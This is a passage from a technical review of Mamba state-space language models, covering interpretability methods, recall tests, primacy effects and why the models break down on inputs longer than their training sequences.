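*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) instead traces a prediction back through the entire network. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of the predicted output and divides it among the inputs of each layer, from the last layer to the first. The total should stay the same at every step. In Mamba, the ordinary rule of multiplying each gradient by its input fails to preserve the total in the SiLU function, the selective scan and the output gate. For SiLU and the scan, *MambaLRP*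 corrects this by treating the input-dependent factors, including the decay factors, as constants during the backward pass. For the gate, it treats half of the product as a constant.

Explanations of which tokens matter to a prediction can be tested by removing tokens in order of their supposed relevance. If an explanation is good, the prediction collapses quickly when the most relevant tokens are removed first, and slowly when the least relevant are removed first. Plotting the prediction against the number of tokens removed gives a curve for each order, and the score is the difference between the areas under the two curves. For a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters that classified film reviews, attention rollout scored 0.43, a combination of hidden attention and gradients scored 0.63, and MambaLRP scored 1.25. Hidden attention thus contains information about which tokens matter, but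 it identifies them less accurately than MambaLRP, which follows the whole computation.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then had Mamba-130M generate ten tokens for each of 127 inputs, up to 8,192 tokens long, from the question-answering dataset HotpotQA. The ten most relevant tokens for a prediction were mostly among the last few before it, but others were scattered across the entire input. When the model completed an album's release date with "1972", for example, the relevant tokens included dates earlier in the text. Some information therefore travelled further than the training length of about 2,000 tokens. However, a top-ten list does not show how much the distant tokens contributed, and a relevant token can lead to a wrong answer.

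Relevance can also reveal when a model reached the right answer for the wrong reason. In a passkey test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that the most relevant tokens were those of the passkey itself.

Whole-model methods also have drawbacks. Ben-Kish and colleagues avoided gradients because gradients depend on the task, loss function and label, and are harder to apply to a single layer. MambaLRP holds the decay factors constant, so it assigns no relevance to a token for changing the decay. It would count a token as irrelevant even if that token's large step size had erased the answer.

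A more direct test is to cut a connection and measure the effect. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set selected hidden attention weights to zero in nine consecutive layers at a time. They used 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all the models they compared completed correctly. Cutting the connections from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last token in the later middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer. In Mamba, however, cutting the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised that probability to nearly 1, even when it had been low. Endy and colleagues could not explain this. A measure that only adds up weights would count this connection as useful, though the model did better without it.

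They also ranked the channels by A and cut the connections from the subject in only some of them. Cutting the connections in the slowest third had nearly the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fastest third had little or no effect. This is causal evidence that slowly decaying channels carry information between tokens. The prompts are single short sentences, though, so the experiment does not measure how far these channels can carry information.

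### What remains in the state

Another approach measures how much of a text one can recover from the model's state. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) ran a pretrained Mamba model on a text and trained a second copy of the model to reconstruct the text from the first copy's final state. For the 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between the original and the reconstruction was 98.6 percent for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 percent for 128 and 66.6 percent for 256. Larger models generally had higher overlap.

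What the state loses depends on content as well as distance. In news texts of 256 tokens, the smallest model's reconstructions omitted 50.8 percent of the numbers, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model's omitted 22.7 percent. Numbers were the most frequently omitted part of speech at every model size.

The evidence about position is weaker. Hossain and colleagues write that tokens at the beginning of a text were missing up to six times as often as those at the end, but the figure's caption gives the opposite trend. The second copy also writes the text from the beginning, so its errors can accumulate towards the end. A successful reconstruction shows only that the information is in the state. The original model may never use it, and a better decoder might recover more.

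In *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025) measure how much of its state a model uses. They compute the rank, or number of independent columns, of the part of the hidden attention matrix that connects all inputs before position i to all outputs from i onwards. If two earlier tokens affect every later output in the same proportions, their columns are multiples of each other, and a single number in the state can carry both contributions. The rank is therefore the size of the smallest state that could pass on the same information, at least when the weights do not depend on the input. For selective models, it is a lower bound on that size. Since small numerical errors would distort an exact rank, they count only singular values above a chosen tolerance, or use a smoother version that weights the values by size.

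In small models with linear attention, gated variants of it or ordinary attention, the effective state size per key-value pair predicted accuracy on associative recall much better than the available state size per pair did. Some gated models had a large enough state for the task but left much of it unused. In the language model Falcon Mamba 7B, the effective state size dropped at tokens that separate pieces of text, which is consistent with the model discarding old context there. However, the measure does not show how far back the stored tokens are, because a state filled with the last 50 tokens can have the same rank as one that holds 50 tokens from much earlier.

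### Moving a fact and corrupting pixels

Behavioural tests measure whether the model gives the right answer, so they don't require interpreting its weights. In their needle-in-a-haystack test, Wang and colleagues hid a statement at different depths in long documents and asked Mamba-Codestral-7B, a Mamba-based language model that accepts up to 256,000 tokens, to retrieve it. The model found the statement less often when it was near the beginning than when it was near the end. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a Transformer, hardly depended on position.

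A low score on such a test does not by itself mean that the state has decayed. In the phone-book experiment by Yarden and colleagues, the models failed mainly because they had written the right entry too weakly. Comparing positions gives stronger evidence of decay, since the statement stays the same and only the amount of text after it changes. But more text brings both more decay and more competing content, and the test does not separate their effects.

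Wang and colleagues also tested image classification on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They fed each image to the model as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, followed by a token from which the model predicted the class. They then replaced pixels at one end of the sequence with random noise. The table gives the resulting accuracy for Mamba, the earlier state-space model H3, RWKV (another recurrent design) and a Transformer.

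| Model | No noise | Last 32 pixels | First 32 pixels | Last 96 pixels | First 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.674 | 0.126 | 0.658 | 0.098 | 0.647 |
| RWKV | 0.474 | 0.150 | 0.466 | 0.138 | 0.460 |
| H3 | 0.654 | 0.569 | 0.654 | 0.477 | 0.650 |
| Transformer | 0.580 | 0.535 | 0.447 | 0.431 | 0.370 |

Noise in the last 32 pixels, about 3 percent of the image, lowered Mamba's accuracy almost to the 10 percent expected from guessing. The same amount of noise at the beginning lowered it by less than two percentage points. Wang and colleagues regard this as a security risk, because an attacker who controls the end of an input can control the result.

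The experiment is less informative about how far back Mamba can reach. Thirty-two pixels are a single row of the image, which can hardly be enough to classify a photograph correctly 67 percent of the time. Mamba must therefore also have used earlier pixels on clean images. The collapse suggests that recent noise overwhelmed this older information, perhaps because the noisy pixels produced large step sizes. The small loss from noise at the beginning is also ambiguous, since the first row may add little to the rest of the image. H3, which also has a recurrent state, lost far less accuracy than Mamba when the noise was at the end, so a recurrent state alone does not make a model this fragile.

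### When the first tokens have the advantage

Several experiments have found a primacy effect, in which a model recalls the first items of a sequence better than later ones. Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, gave a single-layer S4 model a list of 64, 128 or 256 random numbers and then asked whether each of a further series of numbers had been in the list. The model was most accurate for the numbers at the beginning of the list, and except with lists of 256, this accuracy hardly declined as the test went on. An LSTM trained on the same task was about equally accurate for all positions. The decay in S4 does not depend on the input, so primacy does not require selection.

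Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found a related pattern in Falcon Mamba 7B. They gave the model a list of 8 to 128 short statements, for example about who likes whom, and then asked it to complete one. Accuracy was high for the first and last statements and lower in between. The drop was larger when all the statements used the same verb.

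To find the cause, Airlangga and colleagues computed the retention of every channel from the first token to the end of the list. They classified a channel as long-term memory if more than 70 percent of its state entries had a retention of at least 0.7. These channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17. The researchers then took the three layers with the most long-term memory channels and set those channels' decay factors to zero while the model processed the first statement, which stopped their state from carrying information forward at that point. Recall of the first statement dropped sharply. The same intervention on an equal number of randomly chosen channels had little effect.

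Long retention explains how the first statement can survive, but not why the model recalls it better than the middle ones. Within a state entry, a later token never has lower retention than an earlier one. But where retention is at least 0.7, the first token's disadvantage is small, and a write 43 percent stronger is enough to offset it. The empty state at the start of a text may also help the first statement. When Airlangga and colleagues filled the initial state of layer 31 with random numbers between 0 and 1, recall improved mainly for the middle statements, and the difference between positions shrank.

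Random tokens between the list and the question lowered accuracy at all positions, but especially for the last statements, reducing their advantage. The longest lists had only about 500 tokens, so these results show that position affects recall over short distances but do not establish that a model retains the first tokens of a very long document.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, tested much longer inputs with a measure they call Effective Remembrance. They compare the model's prediction after the full text with its prediction when the text starts only at token t:

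EffRem_T(t) = d(q(· | x_0, …, x_T), q(· | x_t, …, x_T)).

Here q is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and d is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The distance is 0 if removing everything before t leaves the distribution unchanged, and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap. In ordinary text, the opening of a long document should rarely matter for the next word, so the distance should be close to 0 when t is small.

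For Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion parameters and a text of 8,192 tokens, four times the training length, removing only the first part of the text changed the prediction substantially, even though thousands of more recent tokens stayed the same. Two other ways of comparing the distributions gave curves of a similar shape. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that decay always erases the beginning of a long text. However, the measure does not show whether the early tokens improved the prediction, or whether the model could still recall any particular fact from them.

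## What happens when the input is longer than the training sequences?

On inputs longer than its training sequences, a selective state-space model may keep its loss flat, lose distant tokens while still handling recent ones, or fail even on recent text. The first two outcomes often occur together, since a model can usually predict the next word without the start of the text. The third is harder to explain, because if decay simply erased old tokens, the model should still handle the most recent text, however long the input.

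Buitrago Ruiz and Gu say a model generalizes in length if its perplexity at every position beyond the training length is no higher than the lowest perplexity it reaches at any position within that length.

### Perplexity of untreated models

In *MambaExtend*, Azizi, Kundu and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity of three released models on the Pile, the text collection used to train them. The paper gives the models' training length as 2,000 tokens.

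| Input length | Mamba-130M | Mamba-1.4B | Mamba2-780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2k | 7.06 | 4.34 | 4.78 |
| 4k | 6.18 | 3.78 | 4.62 |
| 8k | 6.22 | 4.19 | 22.4 |
| 16k | 7.38 | 14.4 | 79 |
| 32k | 444 | 260 | 185 |
| 64k | 46,592 | 6,304 | 378 |

All three models have slightly lower perplexity at 4,000 tokens than at 2,000. Perplexity then starts to rise steeply between two and four times the training length for Mamba2-780M, between four and eight times for Mamba-1.4B, and between eight and sixteen times for Mamba-130M. Although Mamba2-780M's perplexity rises first, it is by far the lowest of the three at 64,000 tokens. The three models differ in both size and architecture, so the table does not isolate the effect of either.

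A model that guessed uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 50,000, so Mamba-130M is hardly better than random guessing on inputs of 64,000 tokens. On PG-19 books, its perplexity reached 995,328 at 70,000 tokens, about twenty times that of random guessing, so it was assigning high probability to wrong tokens.

Ben-Kish and colleagues measured perplexity on only the last 100 tokens of each PG-19 passage. Mamba-1.4B's perplexity rose from 10.3 at 2,000 tokens to 14.4 at 8,000 and 18.4 at 10,000, and exceeded 100 at 20,000. The rise at 8,000 is clearer than in the Pile figures, but the two tests use different measures and texts.

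The same architecture can also keep its loss flat beyond the training length. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained small Mamba-2 models from scratch on sequences of different lengths. Perplexity diverged past the training length only when the training sequences were too short, and larger models needed longer sequences. An 85-million-parameter model trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens began to fail only after training on more than 7.5 times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens for its size, or about 150 tokens per parameter. A model can therefore lose its ability to handle long inputs during training, even as it improves on short ones.

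Newer designs may cope better with longer inputs. In a comparison of 1.5-billion-parameter models on held-out web text, Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-3 extrapolated well while Mamba-2 faltered. Mamba-3 allows the state to oscillate as well as decay. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) compares versions with and without oscillation, trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens. At the end of training, the oscillating version had lower perplexity on PG-19 at every tested length up to 64,000 tokens. In the larger pair of models, with 444 million parameters, the two versions had similar perplexity at short lengths, but the gap was large from 16,000 tokens onwards.

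### When recent passkeys are lost too

Perplexity shows that a model fails, but not which tokens it can still recall. To test recall, Chen and colleagues hid a passkey at evenly spaced depths in filler text made of a few repeated sentences. Every Mamba-2 model except the smallest, which has 130 million parameters, retrieved the passkey almost perfectly from texts of up to 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero at every model size, even when the passkey was near the end of the text. Larger models also generalized worse on language-modelling loss. The original Mamba collapsed similarly, while RWKV-5 and RWKV-6, which have smaller states, degraded less.

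Sources disagree on the training length of the released Mamba-2 models, so it is unclear how far past training this is. Chen and colleagues give 8,000 tokens, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu give 2,048. Gu co-designed Mamba-2, which supports the shorter length. The perplexity figures also fit it, since Mamba2-780M is already at 22.4 by 8,000 tokens. If 2,048 is right, Mamba-2 still found passkeys at four times its training length.

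The 780-million-parameter model could retrieve a passkey from 8,000 tokens of repeated filler, even though its predictions on ordinary text of that length had already deteriorated. Repeated filler adds little new information to the state, so a passkey test can make a model look more robust than it is on real documents.

Ben-Kish and colleagues trained a Mamba-130M model on 2,000-token passkey texts. With ordinary Wikipedia text as filler, the model found every passkey in texts of up to 8,000 tokens and 80 percent at 16,000. At 32,000 tokens, it found no passkey at any of the five positions they tested.

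They also trained the model to pick out the document that matched a query from a set of 11, about 2,200 tokens in all, and then enlarged the set. The documents were in random order.

| Documents | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 74.0 | 64.7 | 45.3 | 24.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

This decline is too steep to be explained by the loss of old documents alone. With 60 documents, the model is as accurate as one that could search only the last 27. If it could still search the last 27 when given 160, it would have found the right document 17 percent of the time. It did no better than guessing, so it must have lost recent documents as well.

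Performance drops similarly on practical tasks. When summarizing government reports from LongBench, an instruction-tuned Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters scored 24.8 on reports under 4,000 words, 10.9 on those of 4,000 to 8,000 words and 5.2 on longer ones.

### Behaviour fitted to the training lengths

In *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026) studied the problem using images instead of language. Their Mamba model reads small patches from random places in a picture of a handwritten character, along with each patch's coordinates, and then predicts what the picture looks like at queried positions. Since the picture stays the same, a procedure that works for 1,000 patches could in principle work for 100,000.

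The models did not learn such a procedure. The standard model trained on sequences of 1 to 1,024 patches. Its accuracy peaked at about twice the maximum training length, collapsed at about four times that length, and soon fell below that of a baseline that always predicts the average patch. Models trained with other maximum lengths failed at about the same multiple. Adding layers improved accuracy but did not change the length at which it collapsed. Changing the size of the state did not change that length either, which conflicts with the argument by Chen and colleagues that an oversized state causes the failure.

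The number of queries mattered much less. Accuracy held until there were about 16 times as many queries as in training. Rathjens and colleagues suggest that queries are easier to process because they bring no new information into the state. This would also help explain why models tolerate more repeated filler than ordinary text.

Rathjens and colleagues also tested how training length affects the model's behaviour. They queried only places the model had already seen, so any change in error had to come from how it processed the sequence. A model trained on short sequences reproduced these places well at first but did worse as more patches arrived. Models trained on longer sequences had higher error at first but improved later, even though they had already received the relevant patches. They were more accurate on long sequences but somewhat less accurate on short ones.

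The researchers also fed two models 16,384 patches of one picture, then 16,384 patches of another. Halfway through the second picture, the model trained on up to 1,024 patches reproduced only the new picture, while the one trained on up to 4,096 still mixed in traces of the old one. This suggests that training on longer sequences slows updating. But the evidence is only qualitative, because the first model was already far past the length at which it had broken down in the main test.

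Mamba has no information about the input's length at the first token, so training must produce step sizes that work reasonably well across all the training lengths. In the standard model, the step sizes over the first 128 tokens were almost the same whatever the total length. When Rathjens and colleagues added a token encoding the length at the beginning, the step sizes varied with length and accuracy improved within the training range, but the model generalized worse to longer inputs. Restricting training to sequences of 512 to 1,024 patches similarly gave slightly better results inside that range and a sharper decline outside it.

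These models were tiny, with token vectors of 16 numbers, and they lacked Mamba's short convolution. Their error curves still resemble the perplexity curves that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found for Mamba-2 on text, so the dependence on training length is probably not limited to pictures.

### A Mamba that keeps its recent memory

*Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) reports a milder outcome. It compares three language models of about 3 billion parameters, all trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. One uses attention throughout, one uses Mamba-2 layers, and a hybrid has 5 attention layers and 23 Mamba-2 layers. They generate text by block diffusion, producing blocks of 32 tokens from left to right. Each block starts as masked tokens, which the model fills in over several steps. The table gives passkey accuracy in percent, averaged over five depths.

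| Input length | Attention | Hybrid | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1k | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| 2k | 12.3 | 53.4 | 75.7 |
| 4k | 1.7 | 37.9 | 32.3 |
| 8k | 0 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| 16k | 0 | 2.3 | 22.3 |

The 22 percent accuracy at sixteen times the training length comes almost entirely from the passkey closest to the question. The Mamba model recalled that passkey with 99 percent accuracy, but averaged only about 3 percent at the other four depths. Recall of older passkeys had begun to decline at much shorter input lengths. At 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 26 percent for a passkey at the beginning and 86 percent for one in the middle. At 4,000 tokens, it was 6 and 5 percent. The model therefore still recalled information only over short distances, but it did not break down on recent tokens as the released Mamba-2 models did.

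On LongBench, the Mamba model's average score was 11.2 when the researchers cut documents to 2,000 tokens and 10.2 when they allowed 16,000. The attention model's score fell from 7.1 to 3.6. The extra text did the Mamba model little harm, but the model didn't benefit from it either.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why this model kept its recent memory:

- **State size.** Its layers have a smaller state than those of the released Mamba-2 models. From the published dimensions, the state carried from block to block has about 4.6 million numbers. That is close to the 4.8 million of the released 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 and far below the 19.3 million of the 780-million-parameter one. By the argument of Chen and colleagues, a small state should help, though the picture experiments found no such effect.
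- **Amount of training.** The model saw 300 billion tokens, or fewer than 90 per parameter. The 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 saw about 385 per parameter. In the experiment by Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, failure appeared only after about 150, although their model was much smaller.
- **Backward reading.** Each Mamba layer also reads the current block from right to left, starting from an empty state. This part of the layer works as it did in training, however long the preceding text is.
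- **Tested length.** Sixteen times the training length is only 16,000 tokens here. The released Mamba-2 models did worst beyond that length, so if the absolute number of tokens matters, this test may have stopped too early to show a breakdown.

The scoring also differs. *Fixed State, Long Reach* counts correct tokens, so a partly correct passkey earns partial credit. Partial credit cannot explain the 99 percent accuracy on recent passkeys, but it makes the lower scores hard to compare with scores from other tests. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

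### Comparisons with transformers

Transformers often fail sooner than Mamba on inputs longer than those they were trained on. Ben-Kish and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on the same 2,000-token passkey task. Pythia was perfect at 2,000 tokens but found no passkeys at 4,000, where Mamba was still perfect. In *Fixed State, Long Reach*, the attention model found even the most recent passkey with 53 percent accuracy at twice its training length.

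Both transformers use rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by angles proportional to their positions in the text. According to *Mamba Modulation* (2025), a common explanation for the failure is that longer inputs produce angles that did not occur in training. Mamba has no position encoding, so it avoids this problem, but the usual remedies for transformers do not apply to it.

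The picture experiments support this account. Rathjens and colleagues also trained a transformer on their task, where a patch's position is its place in the picture rather than in the sequence, so adding patches introduced no new positions. The transformer's accuracy levelled off but did not collapse as the number of patches grew well past the training maximum. The increase in patches that broke Mamba was therefore harmless to attention when the positions were familiar, although attention's computational demands limited this comparison to shorter sequences.

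*Fixed State, Long Reach* also tests NTK scaling, which slows the rotation so that distant positions produce more familiar angles. With scaling, the attention model's passkey accuracy was still zero at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. At 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, both the attention model and the hybrid had results identical to the decimal with and without scaling, on passkeys and on LongBench. This suggests that scaling had no effect at those lengths, so the collapse at twice the training length is not evidence against the method.

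Hybrid models inherit the problem through their attention layers. *Recall with Reasoning* (2025) compares Mamba with the transformer Phi-2 and the hybrid Hymba, all fine-tuned on the same data. On LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, Phi-2 and Hymba scored slightly below Mamba at 10,000 tokens and close to zero at 100,000, where Mamba did much better. In *Fixed State, Long Reach*, NTK scaling raised the hybrid's passkey accuracy at 16,000 tokens from 2.3 to 14.3 percent, so the position encoding accounted for at least part of its failure. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) describes long-context hybrids of Mamba-2 and attention that have no explicit position encoding, and reports that they can generalize beyond their training length.

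## Does a model past its training length forget too much or too little?

Two explanations of the breakdown contradict each other. Ben-Kish et al. and Ye et al. argue that decay erases old tokens too quickly on long inputs. Chen et al. argue that some heads erase them too slowly, so old content builds up and interferes with new content. A failing model should improve by retaining more if decay is too strong, or by retaining less if it is too weak.

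### Accumulated step size beyond the training range

Training fits A and the weights that produce Δ to sequences of limited length. A channel that must carry information across 2,000 tokens needs a small ΣΔ over that span, but training does not optimize what happens at 16,000. According to Ben-Kish and colleagues, the learned decay is therefore adequate for the training length but too strong for longer inputs.

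To test this, they measured ΣΔ from the second token to the last, which determines how much of the first token remains. They chose the first token because it has the largest ΣΔ and so disappears first. In most layers of Mamba-130M, ΣΔ was already large on short inputs and grew linearly with length. These layers process local context, so fast decay does little harm. In layers 16 and 17, which have the longest reach, ΣΔ started small and then grew "exponentially fast". This agrees with the sparse hidden attention map of layer 17 at 16,000 tokens.

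Each of these values is an average over all the channels in a layer, so a few channels could still retain the first token without the average showing it. Ye and colleagues plotted retention separately for 12 global channels in layer 16 of the same model and found that it decayed as the text got longer. They conclude that the global channels limit the model on long inputs, while the local channels work the same way at any length.

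### Steady steps and rising steps

If the average step stays constant, ΣΔ grows in proportion to the length of the text. It grows faster only if the steps get larger later in the text. The difference matters most for recent tokens. The table compares the two cases for A = −1 and a ΣΔ of 1 after 2,000 tokens.

| At token 16,000 | Steps stay the same | ΣΔ doubles every 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ΣΔ since the first token | 8 | 128 |
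| Retention of the first token | 0.0003 | less than 10^−55 |
| Retention of a token 500 positions back | 0.78 | about 10^−9 |
| Time constant | 2,000 tokens | 23 tokens |

The model loses the beginning of the text whether its steps stay constant or rise. Rising steps also shorten its memory of recent text, whereas with constant steps a token 500 positions back is as well preserved at position 16,000 as at position 2,000.

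A rise in the step size Δ also needs a cause. Mamba has no position encoding, and ordinary text at position 15,000 is much like text at position 1,000. In the first layer, Δ depends only on the current token and the three before it, so it cannot drift with position unless the text changes. In layer 16, Δ also depends on what the lower layers have computed from their own states. If Δ rises there on text of the same kind, something must already have changed in those lower layers.

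Ben-Kish and colleagues found a sign of such a change in their passkey test. The step sizes in layer 16 marked the passkey's exact location at positions below about 10,000, but were noisy beyond that. They suggest that the model's limited reach had disrupted the flow of information, but lower layers that retained too much could have produced the same noise. The measurements show that the long-range layers lose old tokens, but not why their step sizes rise.

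### The sliding-window objection

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that models fail past their training length because having processed the earlier text impairs their handling of recent text. They argue that if old tokens simply decayed, the state would always summarize the last few thousand tokens, much as it does near the end of a training sequence. The model would then behave as if it had a sliding window, so its loss would level off as the text got longer, and it would still recall a recent passkey.

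The block-diffusion Mamba-2 model in the previous section behaved roughly like a sliding window, since it recalled the most recent passkey and lost older ones. The released Mamba-2 models lost recent passkeys too, so they did not behave like a sliding window.

Rising step sizes could explain the loss of recent passkeys, but they can hardly explain perplexity near that of random guessing. A layer with a time constant of 23 tokens still retains most of the current sentence, which is enough to predict the next word far better than chance. Forgetting the instructions doesn't explain it either. A passkey prompt does state the task at the beginning, but perplexity also rises sharply on books, which have no instructions to forget.

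### Heads that barely decay

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the state of Mamba-2 370M. They tracked how much of the first token individual heads retained in the 38th of the model's 48 layers. Three heads kept nearly all of it after 8,000 tokens. One version of the paper gives their retention as over 0.997, another as over 0.8.

At a constant rate of decay, the time constant is the distance divided by −ln(retention):

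8,000 / −ln(0.997) ≈ 2.7 million tokens

8,000 / −ln(0.8) ≈ 36,000 tokens

These time constants are lower limits because the retention figures behind them are also lower limits. The values in the two versions differ by a factor of about 75, but both are far above the 1,000-token time constant of the slowest heads at initialisation. With a time constant of 2.7 million tokens, a head would still keep 98 percent of the first token after 64,000 tokens. The growth of ΣΔ is not a problem for these heads.

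Chen and colleagues infer that the model never learned to forget. During training, the state was large enough to hold everything useful in a sequence, so the model could reach a low loss without clearing the state. On longer inputs, old content stays in the state as new content arrives.

There are two reasons for caution. The paper plots individual heads only for the first eight in this layer, out of 1,536 in the whole model. Chen and colleagues also collected their state statistics on a prompt made up entirely of newline characters. A selective layer should take very small steps on tokens without content, so high retention on this prompt could reflect good selection. They report that the state behaves similarly on ordinary text but give no separate retention figures for it.

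### Interference between stored items

High retention causes trouble because a head stores all its tokens in the same numbers. In Mamba-2, each token adds the product of two vectors to the state of a head: B_i, which acts as an address, and x_i, which is the content. If r_(t,i) is the retention of token i at token t, the state is

h_t = Σ_i r_(t,i) Δ_i B_i x_i.

Suppose the layer wants the content of token j and reads the state with a vector C_t that matches B_j. The output splits into two parts:

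y_t = r_(t,j) Δ_j (C_t · B_j) x_j + Σ_(i≠j) r_(t,i) Δ_i (C_t · B_i) x_i.

The first term is the content of token j. The sum is interference from every other token in the state. A token causes no interference if its address is perpendicular to C_t, but these vectors have 128 numbers in the released models, so at most 128 addresses can be perpendicular to one another. With more tokens than that, keeping interference low depends on weak writes, decay, or the interfering contents cancelling out.

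Decay limits how much interference builds up. Suppose the addresses are random vectors of length 1, and all tokens have random contents of equal size, written equally strongly. The dot product of two addresses then has an average square of 1/128. Without decay, the typical interference after T tokens is √(T/128) times the size of a freshly written item, which is 8 times after 8,192 tokens and 16 times after 32,768. With a time constant of τ tokens, it levels off at √(τ/256) times that size. This limit is 2.8 for a time constant of 2,000 tokens. For a time constant of 2.7 million it is about 100, but reaching it takes millions of tokens, so the interference in such a slow head keeps growing on any realistic input.

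Trained models do better than this because they write unimportant tokens weakly and use non-random addresses. But interference can also grow faster than in the random case. In Mamba-2, B, C and x all pass through SiLU, which never goes below about −0.28 but has no upper limit. If the vectors tend to be positive as a result, their contributions add up instead of partly cancelling. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) derives the resulting trade-off for a fixed decay rate, finding that a model needs decay to generalize to long contexts but that decay also restricts retrieval to tokens near the query.

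### Exploding heads

The mean and variance of the state changed abruptly in some heads of the 38th layer once the input exceeded 8,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues call this state collapse, although the affected values explode. In one head they examined at 20,000 tokens, a few outlier channels accounted for most of the increase in variance, while the other channels were fairly stable.

This could also explain why recent tokens disappear, for which the decay explanation has no comparable mechanism. Mamba-2 normalises a layer's output by dividing every channel by the same measure of their overall size, so when a few channels become very large, all the others shrink. A recent passkey can therefore still be in the state but contribute almost nothing to the output.

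However, the heads also explode on the newline prompt, which contains no separate items to confuse with one another. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the state is overfull. Chen and colleagues themselves conclude that the information in the prompt does not cause the collapse.

With weak decay, the state can still grow on such a prompt. If every token makes the same write, the state of a head with decay factor α approaches 1/(1 − α) times that write. For a slow head with a time constant of τ tokens, this limit is about τ times the write, and the state takes several time constants to approach it. If the time constant is 2.7 million tokens, the state is almost four times as large after 32,000 tokens as after 8,000. If it is 2,000 tokens, the state has nearly stopped growing after 8,000. This growth requires high retention, but it can happen without a shortage of capacity.

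The writes to the state also change. Chen and colleagues found that x_t stayed relatively stable in the collapsing heads, whereas B_t exploded, followed by Δ_t. They attribute the collapse mainly to B_t, but the layer computes B_t from its input, which comes from the layers below. A deep layer starts to behave differently because its input has changed, as with the step sizes in layer 16 of Mamba-130M.

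The size of the state may not be the cause. After Buitrago Ruiz and Gu repaired models with further training, the models often had larger states than before. They attribute the failure to states that the model never encountered in training, whatever their size.

### Forcing the model to forget

The best evidence for over-retention comes from experiments in which Chen and colleagues removed old content from a trained model without retraining it. In one, they multiplied each decay factor by 0.9999 and the strength of each write by 0.75.

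An extra decay factor of 0.9999 per token compounds to 0.45 over 8,000 tokens. It shortens a time constant of 2.7 million tokens to about 10,000, but one of 100 tokens only to 99, so it affects almost exclusively the slowest heads. Weakening every write by a quarter does not change the ratio between a stored item and its interference within a layer, because both shrink equally. If interference is the problem, the extra decay probably accounts for most of the improvement.

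In another experiment, they gave the state a sliding window. The state at token t consists of the contributions of the last w tokens plus whatever remains of the state from w tokens earlier. Subtracting the remainder leaves the window:

h_t^(w) = h_t − r_(t,t−w) h_(t−w).

The retention r_(t,t−w) follows from the sum of the step sizes over the window. Chen and colleagues track that sum instead of multiplying thousands of decay factors, which would be less accurate numerically. The method roughly doubles the memory and computation needed to generate text.

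The subtraction removes old tokens exactly from one layer's state, but it is not the same as running the whole model on the last w tokens. The inputs to a deep layer already contain information that lower layers gathered from earlier text, so over many layers, information can still come from well outside the window.

A third method shrinks the state whenever its norm exceeds a fixed limit. On long documents, all three methods kept Mamba-2 780M working beyond 64,000 tokens. Limiting the norm made perplexity clearly worse on shorter inputs, perhaps because it disturbs the balance between heads.

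Erasing more of the old content helped, which contradicts the idea that the model fails because it forgets too much. The subtraction is particularly informative because it removes only the earlier content and leaves the layer in control of the step sizes and writes of recent tokens.

But the comparison used perplexity, which a model can keep low without remembering anything distant. It therefore shows that old content was harming predictions, but the model could also have been losing old content that was useful. Forced forgetting fixes the breakdown by discarding information from tokens outside the window.

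Raising retention instead gives a less clear result. A publicly available script does this by multiplying Δ by a constant such as one half. In the same comparison, it extended the usable length more than threefold, but it raised perplexity on short inputs and the model still broke down eventually. The improvement does not show that the model needed more retention, because a smaller Δ also weakens every write.

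### How training removes forgetting

If models fail because they never had to forget, the failure should depend on how they were trained. Chen and colleagues trained a Mamba-2 370M from scratch on sequences of only 512 tokens and tested passkey retrieval at several points during training. Later checkpoints retrieved passkeys better than early ones on short inputs, but only the later ones collapsed on longer inputs.

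Chen and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Keeping everything improves predictions within 512 tokens, so training gradually reduces the forgetting that the model would need beyond that length. The pattern is consistent with an experiment by Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, in which a small Mamba-2 lost length generalization only after extended training. The pattern is hard to explain by decay alone, because a model that had only learned a limited memory horizon would still handle recent text.

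However, the experiment does not isolate retention, because other things also change as training continues, such as how later layers respond to the state. Tracking each head's retention across checkpoints would show whether it rises just before the collapse appears.

### How training length and recall scale with the state

If over-retention is the explanation, a model with a larger state should need longer training sequences, because it learns to forget only from sequences that overfill its state. Chen and colleagues therefore trained Mamba-2 models of several sizes on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. They trained the smaller models from scratch and started the larger ones from released models.

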